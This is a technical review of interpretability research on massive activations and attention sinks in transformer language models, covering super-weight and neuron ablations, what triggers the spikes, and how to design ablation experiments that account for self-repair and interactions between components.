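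This result doesn't confirm the predicted $x^2$ growth. With the most extreme distribution the researchers used, the largest of 2,048 draws is usually above 1,000. If such a value had entered the FFN directly, quadratic growth would have made the output thousands of times larger than normal, but the output reached only about 400, roughly the size of the model's normal massive activations. The researchers may have rescaled the inputs, but their description of the experiment doesn't mention it. A plot of output against the value in channel 894, with the other channels fixed, would show whether the growth is quadratic.

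Their sweep of channel 894 is closer to this design because it changed only that channel, on the first token of each of ten natural sentences. The table lists the first token's share of attention in the next layer alongside what they report about the massive activation.

| Value in channel 894 | Share of attention | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| +25 | About 0.89 | Present |
| 8.81 (normal) | 0.89 | Present |
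| 0 | About 0.89 | Not reported |
| −2.5 | About 0.89 | Not reported |
| −7.5 | About 0.46 | Not reported |
| −25 | About 0.46 | Absent |

The results varied little between sentences, with a standard deviation below 0.03. The remaining share is as high as 0.46 partly because the first few tokens have little else to attend to. Even if attention were spread evenly, the first token in a ten-token sentence would receive 29% on average.

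An experiment that only zeroed the channel would have missed its effect on the sink. The result at zero is also puzzling. In one random string, the channel ranged from about −0.8 to 1.0 on the other four tokens, which had no massive activations. Setting the first token's value to zero put it within that range, yet the token kept its sink.

This has two possible explanations. The massive activation may have survived at zero, in which case the rest of the first token's input is enough to trigger the FFN. Or it may have disappeared, in which case the sink in the next layer doesn't depend on it. The published results can't distinguish these because they give the massive activation only for the normal value and the two extremes. The paper says that the sink stays high "together with massive activations" from −2.5 upwards, but its example is +25.

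A partial loss is also possible. Suppose neuron 1417 writes the spike, its gate and up rows are parallel, and its gate closes when $x$, the value of channel 894, falls to −5. Above that point, the spike would be proportional to $(x+5)^2$. If it is 400 at the channel's normal value of 8.8, it would be about 50 with the channel at zero. That is too small to count as massive by the usual criterion, but it might still dominate the token's vector after normalisation and keep the sink in place.

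The experiments only partly establish that channel 894 "controls" massive activations. They show that a sufficiently large value in the channel can produce massive activations and a sufficiently negative one can prevent them, but not that the channel's normal value is necessary. The sweep also had no comparison channel. Any channel on which neuron 1417 has a nonzero gate weight could in principle close the gate if pushed far enough, so sweeping other channels would show how unusual channel 894 is. Mao and colleagues report the random-input experiment and the sweep only for LLaMA-3.2-1B. For the other five models, they identified the channel from recorded inputs and supported the choice with the weights.

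### Removing a single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, removed a single entry of $W_{\text{down}}$, which they found using one prompt. In the layer where the massive activation first appears, the neuron with the largest activation gives the column, and the channel with the largest output gives the row. They set that weight to zero, then repeated the search until the large activations were mostly gone. They call such entries super weights, and most models they examined had no more than three.

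In Llama-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7003 to channel 3968 in layer 3. The table shows the effect of removing it, with accuracy averaged over seven tasks.

| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 7.08 | 5.67 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.14% | 763.65 | 1,211.11 |
| Remove 7,000 other large weights | 69.22% | 7.57 | 6.08 |
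| Remove the super weight, restore the massive activation | 50.09% | 476.23 | 720.57 |

The control with 7,000 other weights is good evidence that size alone doesn't make a weight important, because some of those weights were larger than the super weight. It is weaker evidence about the massive activation, since the comparison measures only the model's performance.

Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight reduced the massive activation itself by 75%. They conclude that super weights create massive activations, but an activation of 1,000 would still be 250 after this reduction, well above the magnitude threshold of 100. The reduction can also be calculated without ablation, because removing $d_{kn}$ doesn't alter the neuron's activation and so lowers the layer's output in channel $k$ by exactly $d_{kn}\,g_n$. The result therefore identifies the largest term in the sum, and other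 terms must supply the remaining quarter.

Restoring the massive activation after removing the weight tests whether the damage comes from losing that activation. By the paper's estimate, this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but the true figure may be lower. The table lists identical scores for the restored and intact models on two of the seven tasks, HellaSwag (56.93%) and WinoGrande (70.01%), even though the restored model's perplexity was over 60 times the intact model's. The matching scores could be a copying error. Without those two tasks, the recovery is about 31%.

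Massive activations can be important even if restoring one gives incomplete recovery. A weight acts on every token, so removing $d_{kn}$ changes channel $k$ throughout the text, and restoring one activation leaves the other changes in place.

Removing one weight also directly affects only one channel. Yu and colleagues list a single super weight for Llama-2-7B, from neuron 7890 to channel 2533, but that model has massive activations in two channels. Other models have several super weights for the same channel. Llama-30B has two in layer 4 and one in layer 11, all for channel 5633, and OLMo-7B has them in layers 2, 3, 8 and 25, all for channel 269. Several weights appear to write the massive activation in these models, so removing the first wouldn't test the others.

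### Replications of the super weight result

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, asked whether the positions of these weights depend on the input. They ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2 and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine positions appeared in every passage, and the next most consistent appeared in 63.3%.

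Zeroing the published super weights raised perplexity 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. It also rose sharply in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, although the 2024 paper's list doesn't include Llama-3-8B, so it is unclear where the position used for that model came from. In OLMo-7B, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so the apparent damage can depend heavily on the measure.

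In five other models, including LLaMA-3.2-1B, Subramanian and colleagues removed weights chosen for their size alone and found no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that super weights matter only in some language models. More likely, they removed the wrong weights. Their experiment tested only whether picking the largest weights anywhere in a model finds a super weight. The finding by Mao and colleagues suggests that the largest entries of column 1417 in layer 2 are better candidates in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Removing those would test whether the model has a super weight.

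*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) compresses the matrix that contains the super weight of LLaMA-2-7B, then gradually adds detail back. Restoring the super weight was necessary but not sufficient for recovering the extreme activations, which supports the view that other weights also contribute. However, the experiment can't show which other weights matter, because compression disturbs the entire matrix and a layer without a super weight gave similar restoration results.

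### Removing whole neurons

Oh and colleagues removed neurons instead. They ranked the neurons of the step-up FFN by their activation on the BOS token and zeroed the gate and up rows of the top five. They call these rows massive weights. In Llama-3-8B, the rows contain 40,960 weights, about 0.0005% of the model. In a reverse experiment, they zeroed every other gate and up row in that FFN. The table shows average perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five tasks.

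| Model | Measure | Intact | Top five removed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 8.22 | 122.74 | 20.95 |
| | Accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Perplexity | 5.43 | 7,707.05 | 6.89 |
| | Accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Perplexity | 3.61 | 1,134.77 | 5.81 |
| | Accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

The control, which keeps only five neurons, removes thousands of times more weights than removing those five, yet it did far less damage in all three models. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping just one neuron almost restored normal accuracy, while larger Llama models required about 30. These few neurons therefore account for most of this FFN's contribution to the model's performance.

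Oh and colleagues measured performance after each removal, not the massive activation itself, so their evidence about its source is indirect. The Gemma-2 models have massive activations on the BOS token, but removing the top neurons, or even all the gate and up weights of that FFN, hardly affected accuracy. These models normalise each block's output again before adding it to the residual stream, and their largest values build up gradually over many layers. Good performance after an ablation therefore doesn't establish whether the massive activation survived or whether the removed neurons contributed to it.

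In every layer, Mixtral sends each token to two of eight FFNs, and in layer 2 it sends the BOS token overwhelmingly to one of them. Removing that FFN's top 50 neurons lowered accuracy considerably but didn't destroy the model. Phi-3-mini was much more vulnerable than the larger Phi-3-medium.

### Different methods find the same neurons

The strongest evidence for particular neurons is that three methods identified the same ones. Yu and colleagues looked for spikes in the input and output of $W_{\text{down}}$, Oh and colleagues ranked activations on the BOS token, and Mao and colleagues calculated coefficients from the weights and compared the columns with the output.

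| Model | Layer | Yu and colleagues | Oh and colleagues (top two) | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 7890 | 7890, 10411 | 10411, 7890 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 7678 | 7678, 8811 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 7310 | 7310, 8572 | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 808 | 808, 340 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | – | 2427, 198 | 2427, 198 |

The last entry for Mao and colleagues comes from DeepSeek-R1-8B, a further-trained Llama model of the same size. Oh and colleagues used a BOS token and Mao and colleagues didn't, yet both found the same two neurons in layer 2. This makes it less likely that the source moves to layer 1 when the text begins with a BOS token, a shift the attention measurements had suggested. The layer 1 result of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues may instead reflect a difference in how the papers number layers.

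Other neurons may contribute even when the methods agree on one. In Phi-3-mini, Yu and colleagues found that neuron 808 in layer 3 and neuron 2723 in layer 5 each have super weights for the same three channels. In Llama-2-7B, two of the three methods also pick out neuron 10411, and the single-weight ablation leaves that neuron's weights in place.

### What a single-weight result proves

The experiments intervene on different factors of the same product. For neuron $n$ and spike channel $k$, the contribution is

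$$d_{kn} \times \mathrm{SiLU}(u_n \cdot h) \times (v_n \cdot h)$$

| Intervention | What changes | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the super weight | $d_{kn}$ | One channel, every token |
| Zero the massive weights | $u_n$ and $v_n$ | Every channel, every token |
| Overwrite the gating channel | One entry of $h$ | Every neuron, one token |

Suppose the three factors are 2, 40 and 25, which multiply to give a spike of 2,000. Setting any of them to zero removes the entire contribution, so we can't meaningfully credit the weight of 2 with one share of the spike and the gate with the rest. Shares are meaningful only for quantities that are added together, such as the outputs of different blocks or neurons. One paper can therefore trace massive activations to a super weight, another to the neurons before it and a third to an input channel without their ablations contradicting each other.

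Ablating a single weight and measuring the spike shows how much of the spike passes through that connection. If the model's performance collapses, the ablation also shows that the model depends on the connection. It doesn't show why the neuron was so active, whether another neuron could replace it, or whether the weight would produce a spike in a different setting. On ordinary tokens, for example, the same super weight multiplies the neuron's activation without producing a massive activation.

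A more informative experiment would zero one neuron's activation at the spike token alone and record the signed value in every spike channel after that layer and each later one. Repeating this for each main neuron, then for all of them together, would show how much each contributes and whether anything compensates for their removal. Unlike either weight ablation, this would leave the other tokens' FFN outputs in that layer unchanged.

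## Finding what sets off the source: the token, its position and early attention

In LLaMA2-7B, neuron 7890 of layer 2 responds very strongly to the first token and hardly at all to most others. Its weights are the same for every token, so the difference must come from its input. To find the cause, researchers have changed the inputs to the early layers and checked whether the extreme value still forms.

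A token's vector at the step-up block depends on which token it is, the token's position, and which other tokens it has received information from. An experimenter can vary these three factors separately.

| Change | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Put a different token first | Position, and having nothing before it | Whether the token's identity matters |
| Move the token to a later place | Its embedding (starting vector) | Whether being first matters |
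| Overwrite only the embedding, or only the position signal | Whom the token attends to | Whether one learned vector is the trigger |
| Block attention to earlier tokens | Token and position | Whether mixing with other tokens prevents the spike |

None of these changes alters the step-up block's weights, so if the spike disappears, the block can still produce it but didn't receive the input that triggers it.

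### Nearly every token spikes in first position

Sun and colleagues (2026) put each token in the vocabulary at the start of the input and counted how many developed massive activations.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens that did not spike | Share that spiked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 113 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 111 | 99.65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 300 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 2,477 | 98.4% |
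| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 2,419 | 98.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 106 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 112 | 99.93% |

They add that the same tokens rarely spike later in a text, though they give no figure for this. The tokens that don't spike in first position are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings have hardly changed from their initial values. So being first is almost always enough to make a token spike, but apparently only if the model has trained that token's embedding.

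The probe doesn't show which property of being first matters. The first token is at position zero, and it also has no earlier tokens to attend to.

### How self-attention could produce the trigger

Because a first token attends only to itself, its attention weight is 1 in every head, and the queries and keys make no difference. If $h$ is the token's normalised vector, and $W_V^{(m)}$ and $W_O^{(m)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $m$, the whole attention block reduces to

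$$\mathrm{Attn}(h) = \sum_m W_O^{(m)} W_V^{(m)} h = W_{VO}\, h$$

Sun and colleagues propose that the matrix $W_{VO}$, which is the same for every text, moves almost any first token towards the direction that triggers the step-up FFN. A later token's attention output mixes several value vectors and usually points in a different direction.

Llama and Qwen models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys according to position and add nothing to the residual stream. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the rotation, and its position number can't affect its hidden states. If the same token has different hidden states later in the sequence, the difference must come from the attention blocks.

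That follows from the equations, but the steering itself is an inference, because Sun and colleagues report no experiment that changed the first token's attention output and measured the spike. The path is also longer than one linear map, since in Qwen3 8B seven attention blocks and six FFNs precede the FFN that writes the massive activation, and FFNs are not linear.

A linear map can't send every vector in the same direction, because reversing the input reverses the output. The account therefore requires trained embeddings to share a component that the early layers map to the trigger direction. Embeddings near their random initial values would lack this component, which would explain the exceptions in the probe.

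### Preventing a token from mixing with others

If mixing normally prevents a spike, a later token should behave like a first token once it can't attend to earlier tokens. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in LLaMA2-7B in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. They blocked the token at index 10 from attending to anything earlier and left the rest of the text unchanged. The token became a new attention sink, even though its position number hadn't changed.

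They also produced a sink without touching the attention mask. Let $o$ be a token's averaged value vector and $\mu$ the mean of such vectors over random tokens. They replaced $o$ with

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

and the token's share of attention grew as they increased $\lambda$. Simply multiplying $o$ by $\lambda$ had no such effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger is high variance, since averaging over many tokens makes later tokens' vectors vary less from text to text than the first token's.

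Variance is a property of many inputs, however, and the FFN receives one vector at a time. The formula pushes that vector away from the average, which changes its direction, whereas plain multiplication only makes it longer. The result therefore fits the idea of a trigger direction well, and "variance" may just describe how far an unmixed vector lies from the average. If a token averages 11 independent value vectors equally, its deviation from the mean shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{11}$, so a $\lambda$ of about 3.3 would restore the deviation to its original size.

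The same control counts against an explanation based on size. Peng and colleagues model value vectors as having length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with a shared axis. With attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the attention output is

$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

which is largest when one weight is 1, as it is for the first token. They argue that the FFNs detect this extra length. But their measurements, taken without a BOS token, show only a small gap between the first two positions. In the first attention block of Llama 3.1 8B the average length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at index 64, and in Llama 3.2 1B it falls only from 1.04 to 1.03 between the first two. A difference of 1% seems too small to explain why one token spikes and the next doesn't. Peng and colleagues also describe the first token's output as unmixed and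 stable in direction, which is a more convincing signal.

Li and colleagues measured attention in these interventions, but not the massive activation. They recorded how neuron 7890 responds in the intact model, where only the first token both aligned with the neuron's gate weights and produced a large value in its up projection. A more direct test would have been to check whether the token at index 10 activated the same neuron after the intervention.

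### Separating the BOS embedding from self-attention

木谷, 大橋 and colleagues (2026) at Tohoku University also measured the hidden states. Their paper, *Attention SinkおよびMassive Activationの発生機序の分解* (roughly, "decomposing how attention sinks and massive activations arise"), distinguishes three properties of an ordinary BOS token: it has a particular embedding, it is at position zero, and it attends only to itself. They tested mainly Llama-3.2-3B on WikiText and repeated the interventions in LLaMA2-7B. The conference published the paper without peer review, and the evidence is mostly plots, with no counts over many texts.

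| Intervention | Llama-3.2-3B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the BOS token with one from mid-text | BOS token has a sink and large activations in layer 1, wherever it stands. The new first token has large activations by layer 2 and a sink by layer 3 | Nothing in layer 1. The new first token develops both in later layers |
| Block attention to the first token, layer 1 only | Sink moves to the second token, and both tokens have massive activations | Move not reported |
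| Block attention to the first token, layer 2 only | No move | Sink moves to the second token |
| Force any chosen token to attend only to itself | Both effects appear at that token | Both effects appear at that token |

The best available evidence that an unmixed token can set off the source comes from forcing a token to attend only to itself. The researchers saw large activations at that token, although it was neither BOS nor first. Blocking attention in layer 1 alone is also informative, because later layers attended to the second token even though they could still attend to the BOS token. The sink also moved when the researchers blocked attention to the first token in every layer, but that result is weaker because later tokens could no longer attend to the BOS token.

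The BOS embedding has an effect of its own in Llama-3.2-3B. 木谷 and colleagues traced the layer 1 sink to the direction of the BOS token's key, which has a cosine of 0.52 with the average query, compared with 0.01 for the key of an average embedding. The BOS key is only about a quarter as long (26 against 101), so its length doesn't explain the sink. They also rotated these queries and keys to different positions. The BOS token's score stayed high at every position, while no position made an average token's score consistently high. This calculation covers only layer 1 and doesn't intervene on the running model, but it agrees with what the architecture implies about rotary positions.

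A sink in layer 1 can't be a consequence of a massive activation, because no FFN has run yet. Totals from Peng and colleagues imply that about 78% of the layer 1 heads in Llama-3.2-3B have a sink on the BOS token, and almost none do when the text has no BOS token. Early attention to a BOS token is therefore poor evidence about which FFN writes the spike. The large activation that 木谷 and colleagues report in layer 1 is at most close to the usual threshold, since the scale of that plot runs to about 100, compared with about 500 in the next two layers.

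### Full stops and line breaks

The first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B can spike in the middle of a text, even though it can attend to many earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because of its embedding, which points in nearly the same direction as the learned factors of the early RMSNorms. The delimiter therefore comes out of normalisation larger than other tokens, and in many heads it then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before. Its attention output is close to $W_{VO}\,h$, as a first token's is, and the same step-up FFN amplifies it.

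A larger normalised vector could plausibly make a token attend more to itself. The token's score with itself is the product of its own query and key, so doubling the vector quadruples that score but only doubles its scores with other tokens. If the score with itself is positive, it can quickly dominate the softmax as the vector grows.

This part of the account is based on recorded activations and weights. Sun and colleagues report no experiment that prevented a full stop from attending to itself and checked whether the spike disappeared. The Tohoku experiments show that forcing a token to attend to itself can cause a spike, but they don't show that the spike at a full stop depends on such attention.

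The account also does not easily explain why only the first delimiter spikes in LLaMA2-7B. A second full stop has the same embedding and should be just as large after normalisation. Even if it divided its attention between itself and the earlier full stop, the two have identical value vectors in layer 1, so the average would be the same. They must diverge afterwards, perhaps in the attention block of layer 2. Blocking the second full stop from attending to the first, one layer at a time, would show whether the earlier delimiter suppresses the later one.

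### Repeated tokens

Some language models drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat a word many times. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, connect this failure to massive activations. As a word repeats, the norm of its later copies rises until it resembles that of the BOS token.

They prove that when a fixed prefix is followed by $n$ copies of a token, the last copy's representation approaches that of the token on its own as $n$ grows. Intuitively, the copies share one value vector in the first attention block, so averaging over many of them gives nearly that vector, and the prefix contributes less and less. The last copy's attention output is therefore nearly unmixed, even though it attends to other positions. The trigger seems to be this unmixed output, which a token usually gets by attending only to itself.

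To find the responsible neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked FFN neurons by the size of their contribution to the BOS token and set the top candidates to zero. They kept the neurons whose removal significantly reduced the high norms of the repeated tokens, and removing these also reduced the BOS token's norm.

| Model | Repeats needed | Layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 3 | 7003 |
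| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | 7310, 8572 |

Other researchers found these same neurons by searching for super weights or ranking activations, but this ablation experiment measured the size of the hidden state directly. The result is good evidence that first tokens and repeated tokens set off the same source. However, the hidden state's norm doesn't show which channels changed or how much of the spike remained.

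Many repeats are needed because prefix tokens can still receive much of the attention. If a head scores the BOS token 7 points higher than each copy, softmax gives the BOS token as much weight as about 1,100 copies. This might also explain why some words, including "dust" and "Another", produced no sink in LLaMA2-7B. Nearly every token spikes in first position in that model, so these two probably would too, and the theorem implies that enough repetition should have the same effect.

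Yona and colleagues attribute the first stage in LLaMA2-7B to the attention block of layer 1. Its queries and keys are nearly perpendicular, so a token tends to attend to tokens other than itself, but a first token can attend only to itself. The gate value of neuron 912 in that layer's FFN perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. They did not ablate this neuron, so it may only reflect the difference. The Tohoku result also suggests that layer 1 isn't essential in this model, because blocking attention to the BOS token in layer 2 alone moved the sink.

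Different tokens that rely on the same layer 1 head can apparently have the same effect as a repeated token. Yona and colleagues give the example of "Sch" and "Com", which have norms of 18.4 and 16.5 after the FFN of layer 2, and describe these norms as far above those of other tokens. But the usual criterion for a massive activation requires a value above 100, and no value in a vector can exceed the vector's norm, so this example falls well short.

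As a narrower remedy, they overwrite neuron 7890's up-projection value on every token after the first with its value on the second token while the model reads the prompt. This leaves the first token's spike unchanged and prevents new ones. LLaMA2-7B's scores on the five benchmarks each changed by less than one point, so those tasks apparently don't require this neuron to respond strongly to any token but the first.

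### Models with a different trigger

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so position can act directly on the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports how changing the embedding and the position vector separately affects attention on the first token. The study used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each from ordinary prose, mathematics and code.

| Change in GPT-2 small | Attention on the first token, relative to normal |
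|---|---|
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Swap the first two positions' signals after the FFN of layer 1 has processed them | 6.2% |
| Skip every FFN | 50.3% |

With the second position's vector, the first token still attends only to itself, but the sink almost vanishes, so attending only to itself is not enough to produce the sink in GPT-2. When the researchers passed the first position's vector alone through the FFN of layer 1, a few channels took very large values, which they identify as the massive activations. But the table reports attention, half of which remains without any FFNs, so the experiments provide stronger evidence for what triggers the sink than for what triggers the spike.

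Mistral-7B may depend on the BOS embedding. Peng and colleagues found that removing the BOS token reduces the share of heads with a sink on the first token from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B, but only from 96% to 90% in Llama-3.2-3B. They suggest that training did little to favor a sink based on position in Mistral because its sliding attention window often left the first token out of reach. However, Yona and colleagues raised the norms of ordinary repeated words in an earlier, instruction-trained version of Mistral. Either the versions differ, or an unmixed token can still spike in Mistral without attracting attention. Measuring the spike channel on a first token without BOS would distinguish these explanations.

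### Working back from a single neuron

Changing tokens and attention masks shows what kind of input sets off the step-up block, but not which earlier components supply it. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, offer a method for tracing a neuron's direct inputs. They write the value entering the neuron's nonlinear function as

$$z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s\,(w \cdot u_s) + b$$

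where $w$ holds the neuron's input weights and $b$ its bias. Each earlier component $s$ (an FFN neuron, or one dimension of an attention block's output) writes the vector $u_s$ with strength $c_s$, and $Z$ is the divisor from normalisation. They rank the components by how much their contribution varies across tokens:

$$R_s = (w \cdot u_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c_s / Z)$$

The token and position embeddings and the top-ranked components keep their actual values, and the remaining components are set to their means. $Z$ stays at its value from the intact run.

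Knittel and Pfister tested this on every FFN neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Keeping 5% of the earlier components usually preserved which neurons were active. The score for telling active from inactive neurons, where 0.5 is chance, exceeded 0.9 in most layers. Keeping a random 25% of the components gave about 0.70 to 0.86 in the middle layers. They report no test on massive activations.

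The method could still help explain neuron 7890. In LLaMA2-7B, 19,200 components feed into it besides the token's embedding: 4,096 attention dimensions from each of the first two layers and 11,008 neurons from the first FFN. Both the gate and the up projection would need tracing.

Ranking by variance would be a mistake here, however. If a component has strength 10 on the first token and zero on the other 4,095, its variance is only about 0.024, no more than that of a component that fluctuates by 0.16 everywhere. It would be better to rank components by how far the spike token differs from ordinary tokens:

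$$\Delta_s = \frac{(c_s^{\text{spike}} - \bar{c}_s)\,(w \cdot u_s)}{Z}$$

with the mean $\bar{c}_s$ taken over ordinary tokens only, so that it doesn't contain the trigger.

If keeping a few components were enough to hold both projections at their normal values, those components would be the best candidates for the trigger. Setting only them to their ordinary-token means would then test whether the neuron also needs them. These tests would cover only direct inputs, so if an attention dimension ranked near the top, its own inputs would have to be traced too. This is fairly simple for a first token, because each attention block's output is a fixed linear function of the token's own normalised vector.

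## Checking the result: backup components, interactions and disagreement between studies

Removing one component can change what later components do. They may compensate for the loss, which makes an important component look unimportant, or they may have depended on the removed component, which can make it look like the source even if it wrote nothing large. An ablation can also create inputs that the model never normally receives, or give a result that holds only for one prompt or one model. Most of these mistakes leave a recognisable pattern, and each requires a different extra run.

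### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model built like DeepMind's Chinchilla. It used factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the score (logit) of the model's most likely next token. It measured two effects on that score for every attention and FFN output at the last token.

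- For the direct effect, they passed the output alone through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, with the normalisation divisor held fixed.
- For the total effect, they replaced the output with the one from another prompt, let the later layers respond, and recorded how the score changed. They repeated this with 15 other prompts.

The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, and outside the late layers the two were poorly correlated. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation also removes an input to later layers. In one example, ablating the attention block of layer 18 (in the paper's numbering) made the attention block of layer 20 contribute much more to the favoured token, while other attention blocks hardly changed. Several FFNs that normally lower the favoured token's score also lowered it less.

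The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and could plausibly lead it to develop backup components. The repair was only partial.

Normalisation can look like self-repair. If an ablation makes the divisor in the final normalisation 10% smaller, every remaining output affects the scores 11% more without having changed. But this would enlarge all contributions in the same proportion, and McGrath and colleagues saw the growth concentrated in one attention block, at layer 20, so that block probably did respond to the ablation.

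For a massive activation, the share that later blocks repair is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{total effect}}{\text{direct effect}}$$

If a block writes 2,000 and removing it lowers the spike by 1,200, then $\rho$ is 0.4. A writer without a backup has a $\rho$ of about zero. If a block writes 0.1 but removing it lowers the spike by 2,000, $\rho$ is about −20,000, which marks the block as a trigger. These values need to come from a layer before the step-down blocks, because otherwise a step-down block that subtracts less than usual would look like repair, much as the late FFNs did in the Chinchilla-like model.

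### Two sources, or one source and a backup

Suppose that removing block A lowers a spike from 2,000 to 800. Something else must have supplied the remaining 800, either all along or only in response to the removal. The table compares four possibilities. Its last column gives the interaction, which is the effect of removing A and a second block together minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

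| | A normally adds | B normally adds | Left without A | Left without B | Left without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are independent sources | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| A is the source, B its backup | 2,000 | 0 | 800 | 2,000 | 0 | +800 |
| A is the source, the backup is elsewhere | 2,000 | 0 | 800 | 2,000 | 800 | 0 |
| A triggers B | 100 | 1,900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −1,900 |

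Removing A alone gives the same result in the first three cases. In the second and third, removing B alone rules out two independent sources, but it also makes a real backup look irrelevant, because the backup is idle in the intact model. Removing both A and B is the only way to show whether B supplies the remaining 800.

Recording what each block adds in the run without A would show B's contribution rising from 0 to 800, so this is a good way to choose a partner for the joint ablation. The joint run is still necessary because a third block might compensate when both A and B are removed.

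The size of the spike after each ablation also matters. With a threshold of 100, the first two rows of the table look the same, because the spike stays massive when only A or only B is removed and disappears when both are removed.

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated stages of Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, removing any single stage had some effect, so none of the stages was an idle backup. One stage could still partly compensate for the loss of another. Suppose A normally adds 1,700 and B adds 300, but B adds 800 when A is missing. Removing A alone then reduces the spike by 1,200, removing B alone reduces it by 300, and removing both eliminates all 2,000. The interaction would be +500, so calling the contributions cumulative would be only partly right.

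Qwen3-4B is the obvious candidate for another joint ablation, because a large value returned after Shi and colleagues removed the FFN of layer 7. Removing that FFN together with each later block in turn would show which block the value comes from.

Testing every pair of blocks is feasible but rarely worthwhile. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks and therefore 2,016 pairs, and most of them include a block that adds almost nothing to the spike channel in any run.

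### Removing a component by degrees

A graded ablation multiplies a block's output by a fraction between 0 and 1 instead of deleting it. The way the massive activation changes with that fraction can distinguish components that look identical when removed completely.

The next table gives the spike that would remain in three invented cases, each with a starting spike of 2,000. In the first, the block writes the spike and has no backup. In the second, a later FFN adds 800 if the spike is completely absent. In the third, the block supplies only the trigger for a step-up FFN, whose output grows with the square of that trigger.

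| Output kept | Writer, no backup | Writer with backup | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,001 | 500 |
| 25% | 500 | 503 | 125 |
| 10% | 200 | 220 | 20 |
| 5% | 100 | 174 | 5 |
| 0% | 0 | 800 | 0 |

Complete removal can't separate the writer without a backup from the trigger, but keeping half the output can. Keeping half almost completely hides the backup, however. The reason is normalisation. The calculation assumes 4,096 channels whose ordinary values have a root mean square of 0.5, and a backup that responds quadratically to them. If a fraction $g$ of the spike remains, the backup adds

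$$800 \times \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + (2{,}000\,g)^2 / 4{,}096}$$

Even 5% of the spike suppresses about nine-tenths of the backup's output. A graded test therefore needs several values close to zero, where the total can rise again as the block's own output shrinks.

Published dose tests have either clipped the spike after it formed (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) or swept one channel of the step-up FFN's input (Mao and colleagues). Both provide evidence about dependence on a value, but neither shows how the spike responds as one block's output gradually falls to zero.

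### Damage from abnormal inputs

Ablating a block can make a spike disappear by disturbing the token's vector, whatever the block's role in producing the spike. Suppose an early block's output has a norm of 3, the rest of the token's vector has a norm of 4, and the two are perpendicular. Zeroing the block reduces the whole vector's norm from 5 to 4, so after normalisation everything else is 25% larger. An FFN with a quadratic response would then respond about 56% more strongly to those remaining signals.

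Two random controls help here. The first replaces the block's output with a random vector of norm 3, which removes the block's signal but keeps the residual vector's total norm at about 5. The second keeps the block's output, adds a random vector of norm 3, and rescales the residual vector to its original norm. If the spike disappears in the first control but survives in the second, it depends on the block's output. If it disappears in both, the token may be sensitive to any disturbance at that depth. Each control needs many random vectors because a single one could contain or cancel the trigger by chance.

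These controls suit the blocks before the step-up block but not the step-up block. A random vector with a norm of 2,000 would have values of around 31 in magnitude across 4,096 channels, which is far from the next block's normal input. The average output for ordinary tokens is a better replacement for that block's output.

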